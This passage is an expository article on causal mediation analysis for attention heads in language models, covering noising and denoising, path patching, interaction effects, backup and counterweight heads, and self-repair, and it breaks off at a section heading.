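*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) says that no experiment can enforce the assumption and no data can refute it. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) allows a rare exception for a valid cross-over trial, in which the same patient goes through both conditions. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) says that the usual approach still typically relies on such assumptions, and proposes conditions that concern one world at a time.

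Every experiment on a language model can be a perfect cross-over trial. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, saves the head's output, and inserts that output while running the same model on the clean prompt.

Matching the prompts still matters. If a researcher patches in the head's output from a randomly chosen corrupted prompt instead of the matching one, the average result equals the right-hand side of the formula above. This can differ from the left-hand side, as it does in populations A and B.

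### One name for two quantities

Many papers report a "natural indirect effect", which can mean either the pure or the total indirect effect. Pearl chose "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have on its own under one of the treatments, rather than a value the researcher sets. His indirect effect is the pure one, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

In 1992, Robins and Greenland called their pair the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018). Pearl later renamed both effects "natural", but he kept only the definition of the direct effect. The 2018 paper incorrectly says that he kept both definitions.

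Other authors use Pearl's term, "natural indirect effect", for the total version. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment on and mentions the alternative definition with the treatment off. Tyler VanderWeele's scheme, which Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) summarise in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, divides the total effect into four parts, including the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* applies the scheme and calls the sum of these two parts the natural indirect effect. In the four-run example, each part is 0.5, so the sum is 1.

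Interpretability researchers use both meanings. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, follow Pearl. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, use the total version and explain the difference. They studied neurons in DeBERTa and RoBERTa, and wanted direct and indirect effects that always add up to the total effect, even in a nonlinear network.

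The formula's result also depends on which prompt is the starting point. If it is the clean prompt, Pearl's formula compares the clean run with the run in which only the head is corrupted. That gives 2 − 3 = −1, which is the total indirect effect from the table with its sign reversed. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change.

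Statisticians have clearer labels. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses "pure" and "total" for both direct and indirect effects. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* writes NIE₁ and NDE₀, where the subscript gives the treatment or mediator level held fixed. For a head, it is simplest to state which prompt the model read and where the head's output came from.

### Noising and denoising

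Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions of patching noising and denoising. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into a clean run to find what breaks the behaviour. *Denoising* puts a clean value into a corrupted run to find what restores it. For a single head, the drop in performance from noising is the total indirect effect, and the gain from denoising is the pure indirect effect.

Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, labels its patching modes the same way and uses noising by default. Necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree here. The head in the four-run example contributes but is neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient, because the right name still leads by 2 after noising and denoising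 restores only 0.5 of the missing 3.

The two tests can disagree completely. Let heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An AND model gives the right answer only if both heads output 1, while an OR model needs at least one of them to.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Loss from noising A alone | Gain from denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 |
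| A OR B | 0 | 1 |

With AND, noising finds both heads and denoising finds neither. With OR, the results are reversed. A researcher who runs only one test can therefore miss heads that matter. Published descriptions of the two tests are not always reliable. For example, a figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) associates noising (patching corrupted values into a clean run) with sufficiency and OR, the opposite of the table.

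*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* supports testing in both directions, but it uses "sufficient" more loosely, for any set of components that shifts the model's output on average when altered. A noising patch, which restores nothing, could also show sufficiency by that standard.

Denoising also tends to favour late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. Of these, only denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean value already contains everything the earlier steps computed. A head that restores the answer by itself may therefore do so because it is near the end of a long chain of steps.

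A denoising patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model's computation. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the two names' roles, so the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A damaging patch might bring the difference to 0, which looks like recovering half of the total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits separately to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong one's only fell.

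### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues introduced mediation analysis to the study of language models in 2020, using gender bias as the test case. GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", compared with 31.5% and 2.4% after "The man said that". The ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1. Vig and colleagues reported the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The logit difference rose from about −2.0 to 2.6.

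The attention-head experiments used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", where "she" refers to the nurse, and the other is "was screaming", where "she" refers to the farmer. The treatment changed "she" to "he". The mediator was a head's attention weights, not its output.

Vig and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on sentences from two datasets, Winobias and Winogender. On Winobias, the total effect was 0.12 in the smallest model, 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in the largest. They calculated these figures after dropping the prompts with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 prompts for GPT-2 small. On all 160, the total effect for GPT-2 small was 0.115, so the main results describe prompts they selected for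 showing the bias.

The indirect effects were concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, changing the attention of 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six heads that the search selected were in the fifth and sixth of the 12 layers. A network with random weights showed no such pattern. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the ten match only the net effect of all 144, after positive and negative contributions cancel.

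Vig and colleagues also found that the pure direct and pure indirect effects of the top heads nearly added up to the total effect. Pure effects do not have to add up this way, so the result suggests that these heads interacted little with the rest of the model on these prompts.

The neurons seemed to behave very differently. In GPT-2 small, on the shorter prompts about professions, their separate effects summed to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but some of the gap may come from how the effect is measured. If two neurons each multiply the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9, but together they multiply it by 100 and have an effect of 99. Measured as logit differences, their effects would add up to 2.3 + 2.3 = 4.6.

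The effect was similarly concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. For BERT, which fills in blanks, the result depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

### Heads that carry a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used denoising to find heads that tell a model which task to perform. Their clean prompts contained pairs such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word for the model to complete. The corrupted prompts had the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed a consistent task. For each head they did the following:

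1. They averaged the head's output over the clean prompts for a task.
2. They ran a corrupted prompt with the head's output set to this average.
3. They measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, and averaged the increase over prompts and tasks.

They call the result the average indirect effect. It resembles the pure indirect effect, but uses an average instead of the head's own clean output and measures a probability instead of a logit difference. Using probability can affect the ranking. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

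In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, the ten highest-ranked heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the example answers. Todd and colleagues summed these heads' average outputs for a task into one "function vector" and added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. They used more heads for larger models, up to 100 for the largest version of Llama 2.

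| Model | Accuracy with no examples | With the function vector added | Accuracy with shuffled examples | With the function vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures are averages over six tasks and cover only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples. On 34 further tasks, when the models were given no examples, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2. Adding an average of the whole residual stream instead worked much less well for GPT-J, with 9.5% accuracy on the six tasks when it was given no examples, so the choice of heads seems to have isolated something useful.

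This is good evidence that the heads' combined output is often enough to trigger a task. It doesn't show that the model depends on these heads when the prompt contains proper examples. Testing that would take a noising experiment. The ranking may also leave out heads that only work together, because it comes from denoising one head at a time.

### From one head to another

A head's indirect effect covers every route from the head to the answer, while *path patching* isolates one route. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes it as patching the edges of the computational graph, whereas ordinary activation patching changes a node.

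To measure how much an early head A affects the answer by way of a later head B, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every component. Call A's output a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one.
2. Recompute B on the clean prompt, but replace a with a′ in the residual stream that B reads. All components between A and B keep their clean outputs. Call B's new output b′.
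3. Run the clean prompt under do(B = b′), with everything after B running as usual. The fall in the logit difference is the effect of the route.

In step 2, A has two values at once, since B receives a′ while every other component receives a. No intervention of the form do(A = a′) can express this. In Pearl's 2001 theory, each equation takes new values along the arrows in a chosen set of paths and reference values along all other arrows. Pearl found that some effects of this kind cannot be determined from data in medicine, even when no hidden factor links the variables, but one can compute them in a network.

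Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two structures that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, A affects the answer only through B. In the second, A affects the answer directly while B reads A's signal and amplifies it. With invented equations, where A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Corrupted value goes to | Loss if B = A and Y = 2B | Loss if B = A and Y = A + B |
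|---|---|---|
| Everything that reads A | 2 | 2 |
| Only B | 2 | 1 |
| Only the final answer | 0 | 1 |

What counts as a "direct" route from A to B depends on what the researcher holds fixed. If the researcher lets the feed-forward layers between the two heads recompute their outputs, the measured route includes those layers. The researcher can also narrow the route by passing a′ only to B's queries, keys or values.

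GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching large parts of the model first, then smaller ones, and using path patching only at the end to test which of the components found this way interact.

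## When a head's effect depends on other heads

In the OR and AND models from the comparison of noising and denoising, heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The answer is max(A, B) in the OR model and min(A, B) in the AND model. For head A, the four runs of a mediation analysis give:

| Prompt | A's output | max(A, B) | min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 |
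| Clean | Corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 |

A's total indirect effect is 0 with max(A, B) and 1 with min(A, B), while its pure indirect effect is 1 and 0. Subtracting the pure effect from the total one gives the interaction:

interaction = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] − [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

This gives −1 for max(A, B) and +1 for min(A, B). If the output were A + B, both effects would be 1 and the interaction would be 0. A negative interaction means that the head adds less to the answer when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt than when it runs on the corrupted one, and a positive interaction means that it adds more.

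### Seven groups of heads

Both structures seem to occur in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. Its 26 heads fall into seven groups, described here for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
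| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", pick up the signal and steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

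Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. To check that the name movers copy names, they took the residual stream at a name, applied a head's value and output matrices to it, and converted the result into token scores. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers pass the same test with the sign reversed. They speculate that these heads help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

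The chain from the repeated name to the name movers resembles min(A, B), because the signal must pass through every step, while the name movers and their backups resemble max(A, B). Wang and colleagues found the backups only by ablating the name movers as a group and looking for heads that then became important.

### Why every head has a bypass

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the structure of transformers makes interactions likely. After a layer's heads add their outputs, the residual stream is r + h, where h is the chosen head's output and r is the stream from earlier layers plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. Changing the prompt changes both r and h, but patching the head replaces only h, so information about the prompt can always bypass the head through r.

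The rest of the model computes the logit difference from the sum, by some function Ψ(r + h). Let z′ be the stream on the corrupted prompt, and let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in h and r when the model reads the clean prompt instead. Then

interaction = Ψ(z′ + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z′ + δ_M) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B) + Ψ(z′)

If Ψ is linear, everything cancels and the interaction is zero. In general it equals δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, where H̄ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram that has the four streams as its corners. This gives an upper bound:

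|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

Suppose the stream is a single number, with Ψ(z) = z², z′ = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2. The four runs give an interaction of 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which equals δ_M · δ_B times the second derivative of z², or 1 · 2 · 2. The interaction is therefore small if the change of prompt barely changes either the head's output or the rest of the stream, or if the later layers respond almost linearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched value from clean to corrupted for six heads in GPT-2 small, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

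The experiments behind the pure and total indirect effects both change only the head's output, so the change reaches the answer only through the head. They differ in which prompt the rest of the model runs on. Treating the pure effect as the one that flows through the head alone, and the total effect as the same quantity with interaction mixed in, therefore seems to favour the pure effect too much. Someone who wants to know how the model processes the clean prompt has good reason to prefer the total effect.

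Transformers compiled from short programs, which are often used to test circuit-finding methods, show almost no interaction. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of prompts. These benchmarks therefore hardly test how well a method handles interaction.

### Two rankings of the same heads

When interactions are large, the two effects rank heads differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both effects for every attention head and measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is the same.

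| Task | Change of prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Finding a later year | The last two digits of the starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
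| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Finding a later year | The last two digits of the starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are in meaning. The number of changed words is a poor guide, since the gender and year prompts each differ in a single place. The bound applies to distances between activations inside the model, and a small change in the text can move those activations a long way.

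The gender result is compatible with Vig and colleagues' finding that pure direct and pure indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect for the most important heads on such prompts. This is because a rank correlation over all heads gives the many heads with tiny effects as much weight as the few that matter, and the order of tiny effects changes easily.

The indirect object circuit shows which heads each ranking misses. The results below are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

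| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
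| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

On the clean prompt, L9H9's output already contains the name "Mary" in a form that raises the logit for "Mary". Inserting that output into a corrupted run therefore increases the logit difference a lot, but removing it from a clean run reduces it only slightly because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. Replacing L9H6's output in a clean run even raises the logit difference, by 0.473, so a search that keeps only heads whose removal lowers the logit difference would discard L9H6, one of the three name movers.

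By contrast, the early heads rank too low by pure effect. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the later heads cannot use a restored signal that "John" occurred twice. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 by total effect, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by pure effect. Ranking by total effect also moves the four backup heads that behave most like name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128.

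Choosing prompts with less interaction doesn't fix this. When the prompts differ only in that the two names are swapped, the rankings nearly agree, but none of the four induction heads is in the top 26 by total effect. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so the patch doesn't remove the repetition.

The pure effect of a head also varies a good deal across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

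### Pairs and groups of heads

A head's interaction describes how its effect depends on the rest of the model as a whole. To find out which other heads are responsible, one has to patch heads together. If a researcher gives A and B their corrupted values in a clean run,

loss from both = loss from A + loss from B + cross-interaction

This becomes 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 for max(A, B) and 1 = 1 + 1 − 1 for min(A, B). The signs are the reverse of those for the single-head interaction. A positive cross-interaction means that each head matters more once the other is removed. For larger groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the loss is the sum of the single losses plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more heads.

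In GPT-2 small, the cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. This fits the proposed chain, in which removing an earlier head leaves an S-inhibition head with less information to pass on.

The backup heads fit their label less well. Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, then chose as backups the eight heads outside the other groups whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2%. Only four of these behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Among the other backup heads, L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, and L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The three unresponsive heads all have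 a negative interaction, so a negative sign doesn't identify a backup for the name movers.

The head that changes most in these results is L10H7, a negative name mover that nobody had labelled a backup. It normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are ablated. This change of about 1.5 is larger than the combined change of about 1.1 in all eight backup heads. Much of the model's resilience may therefore come from L10H7 no longer lowering the logit difference.

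Corrupting some of the heads can have a larger effect than corrupting all of them. Giving all 144 heads their corrupted values lowers the logit difference by 3.68, but doing this only to the 26 heads in the circuit lowers it by 4.75. The smaller intervention lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Loss in logit difference | Other 118 heads clean | Other 118 heads corrupted |
|---|---|---|
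| Circuit clean | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit corrupted | 4.75 | 3.68 |

The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is working and push towards the wrong name when it isn't. It therefore makes little sense to say that the circuit accounts for a share of the heads' effect, because that share would be 129%.

### Rocks, boulders and missed causes

Philosophers have long known of such cases. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses their examples to criticise the usual test for a cause, which is whether the effect would have happened without it.

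Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock caused it. This is *overdetermination*, and max(A, B) has the same structure. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it is a case of *preemption*: Billy's rock does nothing, but would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller counts backup heads as preemption and thinks ordinary ablation will find the first cause but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect one would hide the first cause as well. A single ablation can be badly misleading, since L9H6 ranks 142nd even though it writes the answer.

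Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in a network usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference. Partial redundancy is easier to find. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated two early feed-forward layers on the task of finding a later year. The losses were 0.374 and 0.517 separately but 1.107 together, about 24% more than their sum. A cut-off turns these graded effects into a yes or no, so a researcher who drops every component below it can miss redundant causes whose separate effects are small.

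Mueller's other argument concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Let R = 1 if the boulder rolls, D = 1 if the hiker ducks and S = 1 if the hiker survives:

D = R,  S = 1 − R(1 − D)

Counterfactual dependence is not transitive. When the boulder rolls (R = 1), the hiker ducks (D = 1) and survives (S = 1). Ducking depends on the boulder, and survival depends on ducking, because setting D to 0 when the boulder rolls would be fatal. But survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because S is 1 whether R is 0 or 1.

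An early head may strongly affect a later head that strongly affects the answer, yet have almost no effect on the answer itself. Effects would be transitive along this chain if the early head could influence the answer only through the later one, but such bottlenecks are rare because information can bypass the later head through the residual stream. The only obvious bottleneck is the whole residual stream at a given layer, which is too large to interpret.

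Someone who draws a circuit therefore has to decide whether to keep heads that affect only other heads. In Mueller's example from Pythia 70M, a very small language model, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a learned feature for "the next item" with nothing leading into it, because the search had kept only components that affected the final answer. When Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome, he found features for individual numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Keeping every local link would make the graph unreadable, so he suggests more varied prompts to filter out links that matter only for a few inputs.

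### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in whole attention layers, using prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer of their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, they compared two measurements:

1. How much the layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer.
2. How much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

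McGrath and colleagues expected the second number to be at least as large as the first, since ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. In their examples, ablating one attention layer led a later one to contribute more, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. They call the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, though they note that it only partly replaces the ablated layer. They trained the model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout didn't cause the effect.

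Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same gap for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete. They attributed part of the self-repair to the rescaling of the residual stream and part to neurons that normally oppose a head's output, and doubted that it has a single mechanism.

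The gap between a head's direct contribution and the loss from ablating it can arise in quite different ways. In both of these invented models the output is A + B, and A is 1 on the clean prompt:

| Head B | Output with A intact | Output with A set to 0 | Loss | Interaction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight: B = −A/2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Backup: B = R(1 − A), where R is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | −1 |

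In both models, A's direct contribution is 1, but removing A causes a loss of less than 1. The counterweight was already offsetting A's contribution and stops when A is removed, whereas the backup contributes nothing until then. Self-repair and interaction are related but different, since the counterweight produces self-repair without any interaction.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from counterweights. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they varied its strength λ from +1, the clean value, through 0, halfway between the true and false versions of a statement, to −1, the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much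 a later component contributed to the verdict at each strength. Within this range, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

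The straight line counts against a component that switches on suddenly once enough of the signal is missing, but it doesn't rule out backups in general. In the backup model above, B also changes in a straight line with A, although it contributes nothing when A is intact. Backups and counterweights differ in what they contribute in the unmodified model, and Ahmad and colleagues report that some of their components were inert there while others already opposed the verdict. They selected components that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be lower elsewhere. Most of their evidence also comes from neurons on a single task. However, L10H7 in GPT-2 small does seem to behave like a counterweight.

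### Looking for backups after removing the original

A method that examines one head at a time in the intact model can overlook a backup completely. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it. They therefore ask the researcher to name a set of heads S, and measure how much the effect of ablating a candidate u grows once S is gone:

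score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place

In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers cut the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined. The score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

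The 94% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by a similar procedure. A better test was to remove the name movers while holding other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. Holding the documented backups fixed caused a further loss of 0.57, and holding the eight highest-scoring heads fixed caused a further loss of 0.90. For random heads the further loss was 0.27, though this figure varied widely. The selected heads therefore seem to carry out part of the repair.

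Evidence from other groups of heads is weaker. The score agreed with this kind of measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Fitting gates to all heads at once

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues multiply every head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust all the gates together to maximize the probability the model gives the correct text. They therefore don't need to choose a set of heads in advance.

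A gate near 1 can mean either that the task depends on the head or that closing the gate makes no difference. To distinguish these cases, Nam and colleagues continue the fit twice from the same starting point, with slight pressure towards open gates in one run (G⁺) and towards closed gates in the other (G⁻).

| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task needs it | high | high | G⁻ |
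| Interfering: the task goes better without it | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant: it makes little difference | high | low | G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) |

With max(A, B), pressure towards closed gates would shut one head and keep the other, and which one it shut would depend on chance differences between fits. A could then be facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in the next. To test how stable these roles are, Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds for each of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of heads with a facilitating score of at least 0.5, as a range across the four models.

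| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads, with little overlap, that are each sufficient for a task. Mathematics seems to rely on a larger stable core of heads. Some of the variation could also arise because the optimiser stopped at different imperfect solutions. Testing each set separately, with all other heads removed, would help distinguish the two explanations.

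The scores predict what happens when gates are opened and closed individually within a fitted model. Closing the gates of facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right text, closing those of interfering heads raised it, and closing those of irrelevant heads made almost no difference. Heads that patching had identified as important in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct also tended to have high facilitating scores, using each head's highest score over many fits.

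A variant of the method fits gates that keep one skill and destroy another. With this model, Nam and colleagues tried to separate following a written instruction from inferring the task from examples. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, gates meant to spare learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. Gates meant to spare instruction following separated the two skills much less well. They lowered accuracy with examples to 0%, as intended, but also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

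Closing a gate zero-ablates the head, so later layers may receive a residual stream unlike any they normally get. The optimiser may partly avoid such states because it selects gates for good task performance, but it may also find combinations of heads that the intact model never relies on.

### Which experiments are worth the cost

Testing every subset of heads would settle these questions for a given replacement value and set of prompts, but it is out of reach even for GPT-2 small:

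| Experiment on 144 heads | Number of patched runs per prompt pair |
|---|---|
| Each head, noising and denoising | 288 |
| Every pair of heads, noising only | 10,296 |
| Every subset of heads, noising only | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Noising and denoising every head takes little compute, and combining the results with the two ordinary runs gives the interaction without extra work. Mueller also recommends testing in both directions, which would detect both max(A, B) and min(A, B).

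Ablating groups of heads reveals more, but someone has to choose the groups. Wang and colleagues could choose them because they already had a hypothesis about what the name movers did. Gong and colleagues' score takes only two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs, and captures interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed set. But it doesn't show which members of the set are responsible for those interactions, and it depends on starting with the right set.

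Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions as results instead of trying to eliminate them, as epidemiologists do when a risk factor acts differently in different groups. In a study they cite, drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger adults and to protect older ones, so an average over both groups would have hidden the main finding.

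This is good advice, and for L9H9 it would mean publishing all three numbers instead of only the 0.294. But a single head's interaction is more a reason for further tests than a finding about its role. In GPT-2 small, duplicate token heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, yet their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these patterns because Wang and colleagues had already identified the groups. In an unmapped circuit, a sensible next step is to take the heads with large interactions of either sign and ablate them in pairs and small groups.

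## From a head's effect to a claim about what it computes

Suppose two models each read three digits, x, y and z, and answer with their sum. Each model gets its answer by adding the outputs of its two heads, A and B.

| Model | Output of head A | Output of head B |
|---|---|---|
| First | x + y | z |
| Second | x | y + z |

Both models always answer correctly, and in both, patching in head A's output from another prompt usually changes the answer. So head A affects the answer in both models, but the mechanism claim that head A adds the first two digits is true only of the first.

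### What a mechanism claim has to add

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, draw on two accounts from the philosophy of science. In James Woodward's account, X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with all other variables held fixed. Machamer, Darden and Craver describe a mechanism as organised parts and activities that together produce a phenomenon. Explaining the phenomenon therefore requires identifying the parts, what each one does and how they fit together.

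Patching a head is roughly an intervention in Woodward's sense, although researchers usually let later layers respond instead of holding them fixed. It shows whether the head affects the model's output, but not what the head computes. Similarly, a watch stops if you remove either its battery or its quartz crystal, so the stopping doesn't show which of them keeps time.

### The same swap in a network and an algorithm

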